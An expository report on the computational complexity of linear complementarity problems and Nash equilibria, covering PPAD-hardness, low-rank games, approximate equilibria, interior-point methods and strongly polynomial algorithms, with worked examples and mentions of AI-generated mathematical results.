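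A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD, including approximate Brouwer fixed points. Adler and Verma conclude that the LCP is PPAD-complete for strictly copositive matrices, because a symmetric game with positive costs is an LCP whose matrix has only positive entries and is therefore strictly copositive. The LCP is also PPAD-complete for every larger class of matrices for which it belongs to PPAD, such as the copositive-plus matrices.

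This argument does not apply to positive semidefinite matrices or P-matrices, because neither class contains every positive matrix. For example, [[1, 2], [2, 1]] is in neither class. The P-matrix problem lies in UEOPL, a smaller class than PPAD, so researchers do not expect it to be PPAD-complete.

### Turning an LCP into a game

Since bimatrix games are PPAD-complete, every LCP in PPAD translates into one. But the general translation passes through End-of-Line, fixed points and arithmetic with probabilities, and the resulting game is enormous. Adler and Verma found a direct route that adds a single strategy. From M and q they form the symmetric game with cost matrix

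```
C =  [ M   q + e ]
     [ 0     1   ]
```

A symmetric equilibrium has the form (y, t), where t is the probability of the added strategy. The added strategy has expected cost t, and each other strategy i has expected cost (My)_i + (q_i + 1)t. If t is positive, the added strategy is a best response, so t is the lowest expected cost. Hence My + qt ≥ 0, with equality wherever y_i is positive. Dividing by t shows that z = y/t solves LCP(M,q). Conversely, every solution z gives an equilibrium with t = 1/(1 + Σz_i).

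For the example that opened the report, with solution (4/3, 7/3), the cost matrix is

```
C =  [ 2  1  −4 ]
     [ 1  2  −5 ]
     [ 0  0   1 ]
```

and the equilibrium is (2/7, 1/2, 3/14). All three strategies cost 3/14, and dividing the first two probabilities by the third gives back (4/3, 7/3).

The game may also have equilibria with t = 0. The added strategy then has expected cost 0, so y·My can't be positive. This is impossible if M is strictly copositive. For a general M, such a y is a nonzero solution of LCP(M, τe) for some τ ≥ 0. If M is a P-matrix, no such y exists, because z = 0 is the only solution of LCP(M, τe). For both classes, the equilibria of the game correspond one-to-one to the solutions of the LCP.

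For other matrices, y gives a possible direction for a secondary ray, but the ray may not exist. Adler and Verma therefore enlarge the LCP by one variable z₀, which they add to every slack, as Lemke's algorithm does with d = e. The slack of z₀ is β + z₀ − Σz_i, where β is larger than Σz_i at any vertex of Lemke's polyhedron. In a solution of the enlarged LCP, z₀ can thus be positive only at points beyond all the vertices, and these points lie on a secondary ray. Applying the one-strategy construction to the enlarged LCP gives a game whose equilibria yield solutions, rays or one other type of direction, which further computation can turn into a solution or a ray. This last step requires LCP(M,d) to be nondegenerate, which holds for almost every positive covering vector d.

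Two-player games and the LCPs that Lemke's algorithm provably resolves are thus equally hard. The translation also makes it possible to solve these LCPs with any algorithm for games, including those that don't pivot.

### The end of one particular path

In a PPAD problem, any end of any path counts as a solution. The Lemke–Howson algorithm returns the end of the path on which it started, which in the eight-node graph would be node 3 and not 6 or 2. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2011 that finding any of the equilibria that the algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains NP and PPAD. Following a path needs little memory, because the algorithm only has to store the current vertex. The theorem means we can't expect a shortcut to the end of the path,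 even by a method that never pivots. Exponentially long paths alone didn't rule out such a shortcut.

### Games of low rank

In the game LCP with payoffs as variables, z·Mz = −x·(A + B)y, and a zero-sum game can be solved as a linear program. In 2007 Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed the rank of A + B as a measure of how far a game is from zero-sum, which has rank 0. In a game of rank 1, A + B = abᵀ for two vectors a and b, so z·Mz = −(a·x)(b·y), and this single product keeps the LCP from being monotone.

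Adsul, Garg, Mehta and Sohoni found a polynomial-time algorithm for rank 1 in 2011. It replaces one factor of the product by a parameter λ. The column player's payoff from column j is

−(Aᵀx)_j + (a·x)b_j.

Suppose that a·x = λ, so that the second term becomes the constant λb_j. Subtracting λb_j from every entry in column j of A doesn't change which rows are best for the row player. After that subtraction the two players' payoffs add up to zero. So (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when

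- it is an equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which the row player's payoffs are a_ij − λb_j, and
- a·x = λ.

For each λ, a linear program gives the optimal x, and only the second condition remains. It concerns one number.

The worked game with A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] has rank 2, but we can lower it. Subtracting 7 from both of the row player's payoffs in the first column changes no best response, and gives

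```
A + B =  [ −2  2 ]  =  [ 2 ] [ −1  1 ]
         [ −5  5 ]     [ 5 ]
```

so a = (2, 5) and b = (−1, 1). Since x is a list of probabilities, a·x lies between 2 and 5.

| λ | Optimal x | a·x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5/2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 5/2 to 4 | ((8 − 2λ)/3, (2λ − 5)/3) | 2λ − 3 |
| 4 to 5 | (0, 1) | 5 |

The condition a·x = λ holds at λ = 2, 3 and 5. These values correspond to the three equilibria in the earlier table, and λ = 3 gives the mixed one, x = (2/3, 1/3).

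In a large game the table could have exponentially many lines, so the algorithm uses binary search on λ instead of writing it out. At the smallest possible λ, a·x is at least λ, and at the largest it is at most λ, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. (Where the linear program has several optimal x, the values of a·x fill an interval, so a jump can't skip over λ.) In the example, the middle value λ = 7/2 gives a·x = 4, which is larger than λ, so a solution lies between 7/2 and 5. The next middle value, 17/4, gives a·x = 5, which is again larger than λ. Between 17/4 and 5 the value of a·x is constant, so the search ends at λ = 5. In general, the values of λ where the formula for a·x changes are fractions with polynomially many digits, so two of them can't be very close together. After polynomially many halvings, the interval contains at most one of them, and solving linear equations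 gives the answer.

The search finds one equilibrium. Von Stengel has constructed rank-1 games with exponentially many, so no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time.

With rank r there are r such products and r parameters, and the condition becomes a fixed-point problem in r dimensions. Binary search fails at r = 2, because ruling out one point in the plane doesn't determine which half of the region to discard. In 2014 Ruta Mehta proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3, and so for every higher fixed rank. The proof, which does not cover rank 2, starts from the PPAD-hard problem of finding fixed points of piecewise linear functions in the plane.

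Approximate equilibria are much easier to compute. Kannan and Theobald showed that, for any fixed rank r, an equilibrium with error ε can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. Once the r parameters are fixed, the conditions for an approximate equilibrium are linear in x and y, so it is enough to solve one linear program for each point of a fine grid. The grid has about (1/ε)^r points, which is polynomial in 1/ε when r is fixed.

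### Games with very unequal payoffs

In 2020, Allamigeon, Gaubert and Meunier studied the game LCP in tropical arithmetic, which replaces the sum of two numbers with their maximum and the product with their sum. Logarithms behave approximately this way when the numbers have very different sizes, since 10^6 + 10^2 is almost the same as 10^6. The three proved that the tropical Lemke–Howson algorithm needs only a linear number of pivots, and derived another class of ordinary games that are solvable in polynomial time.

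In one simple case, we can find an equilibrium directly. Suppose no payoff is negative, and let N be the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. Suppose also that each column of A and each row of B has one entry more than N times as large as each of its other entries. Each pure strategy then has a single best response. If we start at any row and repeatedly move to the best response, the strategies eventually repeat, which gives a cycle of k rows and k columns. We then choose probabilities on these strategies that make the k rows equally good for the row player and the k columns equally good for the column player.

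Such probabilities exist, and they form an equilibrium. Scale y so that each row in the cycle has payoff 1, and let s_j be the contribution of column j's dominant entry. Row i's payoff is its own s_j plus at most k − 1 other terms, each less than 1/N times some other s_j. The equations have a solution with every s_j positive and at most 1. A row outside the cycle has only small terms, at most k of them, so its payoff is below k/N ≤ 1. The same argument applies to the column player.

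For example, take

```
A =  [ 8   1 ]      B =  [ 1  6 ]
     [ 2  10 ]           [ 9  3 ]
```

We go from the first row to the second column, the second row, the first column and back to the first row. This cycle contains all four strategies, and solving the equations gives x = (6/11, 5/11) and y = (3/5, 2/5).

When one entry dominates each column, the best response to a mixture of columns is always a best response to one of the columns in it. Ordinary games are hard because this can fail. In von Stengel's three-by-two game, for instance, the middle row is the best response to an even mixture of the columns but to neither column alone.

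### Approximate equilibria

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) restates a theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng that finding such a pair in r-by-r games is PPAD-hard even with ε = 1/r. So the fixed-rank result cannot extend to all games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

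The theorem also limits how much random noise can help in computing equilibria. If we change each payoff by at most 1/(2r), each expected payoff also changes by at most 1/(2r), so an exact equilibrium of the changed game is a 1/r-approximate equilibrium of the original. An algorithm that was usually fast on slightly perturbed games would therefore also find approximate equilibria of the hard games quickly. By contrast, the simplex method is fast on average when random noise perturbs a linear program.

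Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is easier when ε is fixed, say at 1/10. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every n-by-n game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a list of about 12 ln n/ε² pure strategies, with repetitions allowed. If the lists are drawn at random from an exact equilibrium, this many draws make it very likely that all n pure strategies of each player have average payoffs against the opponent's list close to their true expected payoffs. Trying all lists takes n^O(log n/ε²) steps, which is called quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically in n. The algorithm is of theoretical rather than practical interest. With n = 100 and ε = 1/10, the lists have about 5,500 entries, and there are far more of them than pairs of supports.

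Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. One that Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published guarantees ε = 1/2 in three steps.

1. Pick any row i, and let column j be a best response to it.
2. Let row k be a best response to column j.
3. The row player mixes i and k equally, and the column player plays j.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let column j be a best response to some row i, and let row k be a best response to j. If the row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each and the column player plays j, neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies. The row player already plays a best response half of the time, and the column player's choice is a best response whenever the row player plays i. In the other half, each could gain at most 1. In the game with A = [[8, 1], [2, 10]] and B = [[1, 6], [9, 3]], starting from the first row gives the second column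 and then the second row. With all payoffs divided by 10, the row player could gain 0.45 by switching and the column player 0.05.

Researchers lowered the guarantee from 1/2 to 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393, and fifteen years later to 1/3. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954. Like the two algorithms before it, this one first reduces the larger of the two players' possible gains until no small change helps, then mixes the strategies it has found. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

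*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves a matching lower bound for small constant errors. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End-of-Line with circuits of total size m takes about 2^m steps, up to powers of log m in the exponent. Under this assumption, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a game with n strategies takes n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) steps. Up to the o(1) term, this is the running time of the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. The bound needs this stronger assumption because, if the problem were PPAD-hard, that algorithm would solve all of PPAD in quasipolynomial time. The error here is an absolute amount. If the permitted gain is instead a fraction of the payoff, the problem is PPAD-complete even for constant fractions, as Daskalakis proves in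 *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*.

The bound is quasipolynomial because the translation turns a circuit of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n strategies. Then n is about (log N)², so 2^n steps are about N^(log N).

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Rubinstein's bound, under the same assumption, to every ε below 1 for games with a large enough constant number of players.

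### The results of October 2026

Two AI-generated results of October 2026 concern these assumptions. The first is a PCP theorem for PPAD. The original PCP theorem implies that for some NP-complete problems, even satisfying most of the constraints is hard. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a counterpart for PPAD. It uses circuits whose gates do approximate arithmetic and may feed back into each other, so that finding consistent values is a fixed-point problem. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates, each up to a small constant error, is as hard as End-of-Line, and that translating End-of-Line into this problem lengthens it only by logarithmic factors.

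Rubinstein had to work without a PCP theorem for PPAD. The standard way to prove quasipolynomial bounds needs one, as his summary *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains. OpenAI has since published a proof in the release of 722 manuscripts that Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026). It appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

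The lower bound for two-player games remains conditional on the time hypothesis, which the theorem does not replace. The lower bounds in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relied on both the conjecture and the time hypothesis, and with the theorem they need only the time hypothesis. The constants in the theorem have to be small, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions of violated gates above which the task is solvable in polynomial time.

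The second result is the refutation of the original Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of making a formula true when each clause has three variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. OpenAI found an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, up to a polynomial factor, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, and both companies checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

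These algorithms also speed up End-of-Line. A formula with about as many variables as the circuits have gates can express that a node is an end other than s, so we can search for one with a 3-SAT algorithm. This refutes any version of the hypothesis for PPAD with a lower bound of 2^(cn) steps. But Rubinstein's version allows for powers of log n in the exponent, and the new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than a factor of √log n, so, as Deng and colleagues note, the refutation doesn't directly contradict it. Rubinstein's lower bound is also unaffected, since its o(1) term already absorbs savings of this size.

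Some related results did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT. One shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with near-optimal total payoff would refute the hypothesis. This is no longer an argument against such an algorithm. But the algorithm would also solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, far fewer than the new algorithms need, so finding one would still take a second breakthrough.

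## Positive semidefinite matrices and interior-point methods

An LCP is monotone if its matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning that x·Mx is never negative. The hardness results for two-player games don't apply to monotone LCPs, and interior-point methods solve all of them in polynomial time. These methods keep every variable positive until the end, whereas a pivoting method always has some variables at zero. Lemke's algorithm, a pivoting method, also solves monotone LCPs, but Fathi's examples show that it can take exponentially many pivots even when M is symmetric and positive definite.

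### A convex program with minimum zero

The existence proof for positive definite matrices minimized z·w = z·(Mz + q) over the points with z ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0, because among these points z·w is zero exactly at the solutions of the LCP. The only quadratic term in this objective is z·Mz, so the objective is convex exactly when M is positive semidefinite.

Convexity means that every local minimum is a global one, but we also need the minimum to be zero. If the feasible region isn't empty, the objective attains its minimum, and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, with the same nonnegative vectors u and s as in the earlier proof, give

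(z − u)·Mᵀ(z − u) = −z·w − u·s.

If M is positive semidefinite, the left side can't be negative, so z·w = 0. A monotone LCP therefore has a solution whenever some point satisfies its linear inequalities. This can fail for other LCPs. In the subset-sum LCP with target 7, many points satisfy the inequalities, but z·w is positive at all of them.

If M is skew-symmetric, z·Mz is zero and the objective is q·z, so the LCP is a linear program. For a general positive semidefinite M, it is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that these can be solved in polynomial time. Interior-point methods, which came later, are much faster.

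### The central path

Call a feasible point interior if every z_i and every w_i is positive. For a number μ > 0, replace complementarity by the condition that all the products are equal to μ:

w = Mz + q, z > 0, w > 0, and z_i w_i = μ for every i.

As μ falls to zero, the solutions of this system trace the central path, which leads to a solution of the LCP. For example, when M = 1 and q = −1, the condition is z(z − 1) = μ. Its positive solution is (1 + √(1 + 4μ))/2, which falls to 1 as μ does to zero.

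There is at most one central point for each μ. Suppose (z, w) and (z', w') both qualify. If z_i is larger than z'_i, then w_i must be smaller than w'_i, so (z_i − z'_i)(w_i − w'_i) is negative unless the two points agree in coordinate i. But these products sum to (z − z')·M(z − z'), which can't be negative, so the two points are the same. If the region has an interior point, a central point exists for every μ. It minimizes z·w − μ Σ ln(z_i w_i), where the logarithms keep every variable away from zero.

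If M is not positive semidefinite, the central path may have no point, or more than one, for a given μ > 0. For example, when M = −1 and q = 1, the condition is z(1 − z) = μ, which has no solution when μ > 1/4 and two when 0 < μ < 1/4.

Ma and colleagues credit the first polynomial-time interior-point method for monotone LCPs to Kojima, Mizuno and Yoshise, who published it in 1989. Their method follows the central path approximately:

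1. Start at an interior point near the path, for some large μ.
2. Lower μ slightly to a new target μ'.
3. Take one Newton step towards the central point for μ'.
4. Repeat until μ is tiny, then round to an exact solution.

### The Newton step

We look for changes Δz and Δw that make every product equal to μ'. Since w = Mz + q must continue to hold, Δw = MΔz. Multiplying out (z_i + Δz_i)(w_i + Δw_i) = μ' gives a quadratic equation, and Newton's method drops its quadratic term Δz_iΔw_i:

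w_iΔz_i + z_iΔw_i = μ' − z_i w_i for every i.

Dividing row i by z_i turns this into a linear system for Δz whose matrix is M plus a diagonal matrix with the positive entries w_i/z_i. As *Fast Solutions to Projective Monotone Linear Complementarity Problems* (2012) points out, this matrix is positive definite if M is positive semidefinite, so the system has exactly one solution. In the broken example, with M = −1 and q = 1, the system is (1 − 2z)Δz = μ' − z(1 − z), which has no solution at z = 1/2 unless μ' = 1/4.

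Take the example that opened the report, with M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and q = (−5, −6), and start at z = (5/2, 3). Then w = (3, 5/2), and both products are 15/2, so this point lies exactly on the central path. If we want to lower μ by r, the equations are

- 3Δz₁ + (5/2)(2Δz₁ + Δz₂) = −r, or 8Δz₁ + (5/2)Δz₂ = −r,
- (5/2)Δz₂ + 3(Δz₁ + 2Δz₂) = −r, or 3Δz₁ + (17/2)Δz₂ = −r.

The solution is Δz = −(r/121)(12, 10). Here are a cautious step, with r = 1.21, and a bold one, with r = 6.05:

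| Target μ' | Δz | New z | New w | New products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.29 | (−0.12, −0.10) | (2.38, 2.90) | (2.66, 2.18) | 6.33 and 6.32 |
| 1.45 | (−0.60, −0.50) | (1.90, 2.50) | (1.30, 0.90) | 2.47 and 2.25 |

The cautious step reaches its target almost exactly. The bold step overshoots its target products by 1.02 and 0.80, the values of the dropped terms Δz_iΔw_i, but makes far more progress.

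### Why √n·L steps are enough

After a Newton step, each product is exactly μ' + Δz_iΔw_i, so we have to show that the dropped terms are small. Divide the i-th Newton equation by √(z_i w_i) and write it as a_i + b_i = h_i, where

- a_i = Δz_i √(w_i/z_i),
- b_i = Δw_i √(z_i/w_i),
- h_i = (μ' − z_i w_i)/√(z_i w_i).

Then a_i b_i = Δz_iΔw_i. Squaring and adding over i gives

Σ a_i² + Σ b_i² + 2Δz·MΔz = Σ h_i².

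Because M is positive semidefinite, Δz·MΔz can't be negative, so the a_i and b_i can't be large when the h_i are small. If Δz·MΔz could be very negative, large steps in z and w could cancel in the sum. Since |a_i b_i| is at most half of a_i² + b_i², the dropped terms add up to at most ½ Σ h_i² in absolute value. The argument still works if M is only nearly positive semidefinite, but the method then needs more iterations.

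We call a point close to the path if the vector of relative errors z_i w_i/μ − 1 has Euclidean length at most 1/4. From such a point, we set μ' = (1 − 1/(4√n))μ.

- The vector of differences μ' − z_i w_i has length at most μ/4 + μ/4 = μ/2.
- Each z_i w_i is at least 3μ/4, so Σ h_i² is at most (μ²/4)/(3μ/4) = μ/3.
- The dropped terms therefore add up to at most μ/6, which is at most 2μ'/9.

Since 2/9 is less than 1/4, the new point is close to the path for μ'. No variable becomes negative, because the products stay positive throughout the step. For n = 2, the argument allows μ to fall by up to 17.7 percent, and the cautious step above lowered it by 16 percent.

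μ falls by a constant factor about every 4√n steps. It must fall from 2^O(L) to 2^(−O(L)), so the method takes O(√n·L) iterations. Solving an n-by-n linear system from scratch takes about n³ operations, so doing this at every iteration would take about n^3.5·L in total. Kojima, Mizuno and Yoshise reduced this to O(n³L) by reusing the inverse matrix from earlier steps and correcting it only for coordinates that had changed noticeably. Ma and colleagues analyse a variant of the Newton step that uses μ'/z_i in place of w_i. The relative error of each product is then exactly (Δz_i/z_i)², and for monotone LCPs the new length of the error vector is at most the square of its old length.

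### Starting and finishing

An LCP may have no obvious interior point, or none at all. Ma and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which adds n variables v_i and n slacks t_i:

w = Mz + q + v and t = k − z, with v complementary to t.

In a Cournot market, this would add capacity limits. Firm i can't produce more than k_i, and v_i is the profit it would gain from one more unit of capacity. The enlarged matrix is

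```
[  M   I ]
[ −I   0 ]
```

which is positive semidefinite whenever M is, because the terms z·v and −v·z cancel.

To choose the limits, let B be an integer with O(L) bits that is larger than all the numbers in M and q and all the coordinates of the region's vertices. Set z_i = 2B and w_i = 4nB², so that z_i w_i = 8nB³. Let v = w − Mz − q, which is positive, and choose k so that each v_i t_i also equals 8nB³. This point lies on the central path of the enlarged problem, with μ = 8nB³.

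A solution with v = 0 solves the original LCP. If some v_i is positive, the original LCP has no solution. If it had one, it would have one at a vertex, where every z_i ≤ B, far below the limit k. Adding v = 0 would then give a solution of the enlarged problem with every t_i > 0. But t_i and v_i are complementary, and if a variable is positive in one solution of a monotone LCP, its complement must be zero in every solution. For example, if M = 0 and q = −1, the original problem has w = −1, which violates w ≥ 0, and the enlarged one has the single solution z = k, v = 1.

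At the other end, the method stops at a point where z·w is tiny but not zero. To find an exact solution, we only need to know which variables are zero in it. Let (z̄, w̄) be any solution. Since (z − z̄)·(w − w̄) can't be negative,

z̄·w + z·w̄ ≤ z·w.

On the central path, z·w = nμ and w_i = μ/z_i, so every solution (z̄, w̄) satisfies z̄_i ≤ n z_i and w̄_i ≤ n w_i. By Cramer's rule, the nonzero coordinates of a vertex are fractions whose denominators have O(L) bits, so we can choose B large enough that none of them is below 1/B. Once μ is below 1/(n²B²), at least one of z_i and w_i is below 1/(nB) for each i. That variable is below 1/B in every solution, so it is zero in any solution at a vertex. We set that variable to zero for each i and solve one linear program for the rest, which gives a point that satisfies complementarity exactly.

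In the example, the feasible region has three vertices, (4/3, 7/3), (0, 5) and (6, 0), where w₁ is either 0 or 7 and w₂ is either 0 or 4. After the bold step, z = (1.9, 2.5) and z·w = 4.72, so the solution has w̄₁ ≤ 4.72/1.9 ≈ 2.5 and w̄₂ ≤ 4.72/2.5 ≈ 1.9. Since the solution is a vertex, both slacks must be zero, and solving w₁ = w₂ = 0 gives z̄ = (4/3, 7/3).

### Which equilibrium problems are monotone

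The LCP for a zero-sum game has a positive semidefinite matrix if we keep the payoffs as variables. Its feasible region has no interior, because the slacks 1 − e·x and e·x − 1 can't both be positive, so we apply the interior-point method to an enlarged problem that does have one. The method also solves any game that becomes zero-sum when we add a constant to a column of A or a row of B, since this changes no best response. With the sequence form, the running time for a zero-sum game tree is polynomial in the size of the tree.

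Cournot markets with linear demand are monotone for any number of firms and any unit costs, with or without capacity limits. They remain monotone if marginal costs fall with output, as long as they fall no faster than the price does (d ≤ 1 in the earlier notation). At d = 1, two equally efficient firms can divide the total output in any way. A pivoting method then stops at a vertex, where one firm produces everything, while the central path is symmetric between the firms and leads to the equal division.

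Convex quadratic programs are monotone too, but a monotone LCP need not be the optimality condition of a program in the original variables. Suppose that firm 2's output lowers the price firm 1 gets, but not the other way round. Then M could be

```
[ 2  1 ]
[ 0  2 ]
```

which is positive definite but not symmetric. No single function of the outputs has these marginal profits as its derivatives, yet z·w is still convex and the method works unchanged.

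Bimatrix games that aren't equivalent to zero-sum games stay outside.

### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

The bound of √n·L iterations depends on L. Stating the firms' costs to a thousand decimal places instead of two doesn't change the number of firms, but the method has to follow the path to a much smaller μ. An algorithm is strongly polynomial, as Gaussian elimination is, if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the dimensions alone and the numbers it computes don't become too long. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls running times that depend on L weakly polynomial. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method for linear programming has such a running time.

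Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. In 1986 Éva Tardos came close with an algorithm whose number of operations depends on the constraint matrix but not on the costs or the right-hand sides. In *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2025) settled the case in which every row, or every column, of the constraint matrix has at most two nonzero entries.

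OpenAI settled the general case on November 24, 2026, with a deterministic algorithm (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Lean has checked the key claims. A companion paper proves that some polytopes have pairs of vertices that no path of polynomially many edges connects. As Huiberts explains, a simplex method that visits only exact vertices therefore can't run in polynomial time. The practical effect is small, since the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), and simplex methods that slightly perturb the bounds do run in polynomial time.

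With the new algorithm, we can solve every LCP with a skew-symmetric matrix, and every zero-sum game, in strongly polynomial time. We can also decide in strongly polynomial time whether a monotone LCP has a solution, because we only have to check whether its linear inequalities are feasible. Interior-point methods for finding a solution still take time that depends on L, because they must follow the central path until rounding becomes possible. *Interior-Point Algorithms for Monotone Linear Complementarity Problem Based on Different Predictor Directions* (2025) cites a strongly polynomial procedure for the rounding itself.

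Nobody seems to have published a strongly polynomial algorithm for general monotone LCPs. The nearest result is in *Extending Tardos's Theorem to Separable Convex Quadratic Programming* (Cui, Li and Miao, October 2026), which treats programs with constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0 whose cost is a sum of terms ½q_e x_e² + c_e x_e. The number of operations depends only on the dimensions and on A. The algorithm repeatedly computes a point within a known distance ε of an optimum. If a coordinate of that point exceeds ε, it is positive in the optimum, so its complementary slack is zero there. Each round identifies at least one more such slack, and the algorithm then finishes by solving linear programs. To make the operation count independent of L, the algorithm replaces the cost coefficients with shorter integers that rank the relevant integer points in the same order. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol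 found this part of the construction.

Cournot markets fit this form if we make total output a variable. With price a − bQ and unit costs c_i, the equilibrium minimizes

½bQ² + Σ (½bz_i² + (c_i − a)z_i) subject to Q = Σ z_i and z ≥ 0.

The only constraint coefficients are 1 and −1, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial here. Sorting the firms by cost is enough for one market, but the same form covers firms that sell in many markets and have limited capacity. It also covers traffic equilibria in which the delay on each road grows linearly with the traffic, because these equilibria minimize a separable quadratic cost.

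The proof fails when the cost contains products of different variables. Cui and colleagues explain that extending it to all positive semidefinite cost matrices looked ambitious because the extension would have given a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. This follows because we can test whether Bx = d has a nonnegative solution by minimizing ½|Bx − d|² over x ≥ 0. The linear programming algorithm from November removes this reason for thinking the extension out of reach, but it does not provide the extension.

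## Copositive and inverse copositive matrices

A matrix M is copositive if z·Mz ≥ 0 whenever z ≥ 0. All positive semidefinite matrices and all matrices without negative entries are copositive. Although z is always nonnegative in an LCP, the fast algorithms for monotone LCPs don't extend to copositive ones unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial algorithm. This is because finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and the game's cost form is an LCP with q = −e and a matrix without negative entries.

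A polynomial-time result for copositive matrices does exist, but it requires q ≥ 0. Without that condition it would cover every two-player game.

### Existence and speed

The ray arguments for Lemke's algorithm settle whether a solution exists when M is strictly copositive or copositive-plus. If M is only copositive, even deciding whether a solution exists is hard.

To see this, start from a theorem of Gilboa and Zemel, which Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues (2006) restate in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games*. It is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy on a given list. Take the cost form of the game, and for each listed strategy k add a row

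w_new = Bz_k − 1,

where B is a very large number. The new variable z_new appears in no row and can be zero. The enlarged LCP has a solution exactly when the game has an equilibrium with z_k ≥ 1/B for every listed k. If the game has any equilibrium that uses all these strategies, it has one in which none of the z_k is extremely small, so a B with polynomially many digits is enough. The enlarged matrix still has no negative entries, so it is copositive.

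| M | Does a solution exist? | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| strictly copositive | always | PPAD-complete |
| copositive-plus | linear programming decides | PPAD-complete |
| copositive | NP-complete to decide | PPAD-hard even if one is sure to exist |
| copositive, with q ≥ 0 | always | z = 0 |

### A potential function

The result for q ≥ 0 comes from Ye and Pardalos (1991), who describe in *A class of linear complementarity problems solvable in polynomial time* an interior-point method that does not follow the central path. It starts at a point where all z_i and w_i are positive and repeatedly lowers the potential

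ψ = ρ ln(z·w) − Σ ln(z_i w_i), with ρ = 2n + √(2n).

The first term falls as z·w falls, and the second keeps the variables away from zero. Since the arithmetic mean of the products z_i w_i is at least their geometric mean, ψ ≥ (ρ − n) ln(z·w) + n ln n. Lowering ψ far enough therefore forces z·w towards zero.

For each step, the method measures changes relative to the current values, as Δz_i/z_i and Δw_i/w_i, and looks for the direction in which ψ falls fastest. Because Δw must equal MΔz, only some directions are allowed. Projecting the gradient of ψ onto them gives a vector p with 2n coordinates,

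- (ρ/z·w) z_i (w + Mᵀπ)_i − 1 for each i, and
- (ρ/z·w) w_i (z − π)_i − 1 for each i,

where π is the vector that makes p as short as possible. Computing π means solving one linear system. The method then moves in the direction −p, with a relative step of length 1/(ρ + 2). If p has length at least 1, this lowers ψ by at least 1/(2(ρ + 2)).

The method can stall only where p is shorter than 1. At such a point no coordinate of p can be −1 or less, so every entry of w + Mᵀπ and of z − π is positive. The coordinates of p also can't add up to √(2n) or more. Since Mz − w = −q, their sum is

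(ρ/z·w)(2z·w − q·π) − 2n.

This is below √(2n) only if 2z·w − q·π < z·w, which means q·π > z·w. So the method stalls only if some π satisfies all three of

- z − π > 0,
- w + Mᵀπ > 0,
- q·π > z·w.

For example, if M = −1 and q = 1, the solutions are z = 0 and z = 1. At z = 1/2, the potential is at its maximum, and any π between 1/4 and 1/2 satisfies the three conditions. If the method starts at z = 1/10 instead, it moves toward z = 0.

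Ye (1997), in *Interior Point Algorithms*, defines a class containing every pair (M,q) whose feasible region has an interior point and for which no such π exists at any interior point. For these pairs, the potential keeps falling until z·w is tiny. From a suitable starting point, it has to fall by about nL, which takes about n²L steps of n³ operations each. Solving one linear program then gives an exact solution. For each i, at least one of z_i and w_i is tiny, so we minimize the sum of these tiny variables over the feasible region. The minimum is at a vertex, where every coordinate is either zero or not tiny, so these variables are all zero there.

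Ye notes that there may be no polynomial-time test for whether (M,q) belongs to the class. The method can be used without such a test, because if it stalls, the current z, w and π prove that (M,q) is outside the class.

### Three cases in which the method cannot stall

**M positive semidefinite, any q.** If z − π and w + Mᵀπ are both positive, so is their product:

0 < (z − π)·(w + Mᵀπ) = z·w − q·π − π·Mπ.

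Since π·Mπ can't be negative, q·π < z·w, which contradicts the third condition.

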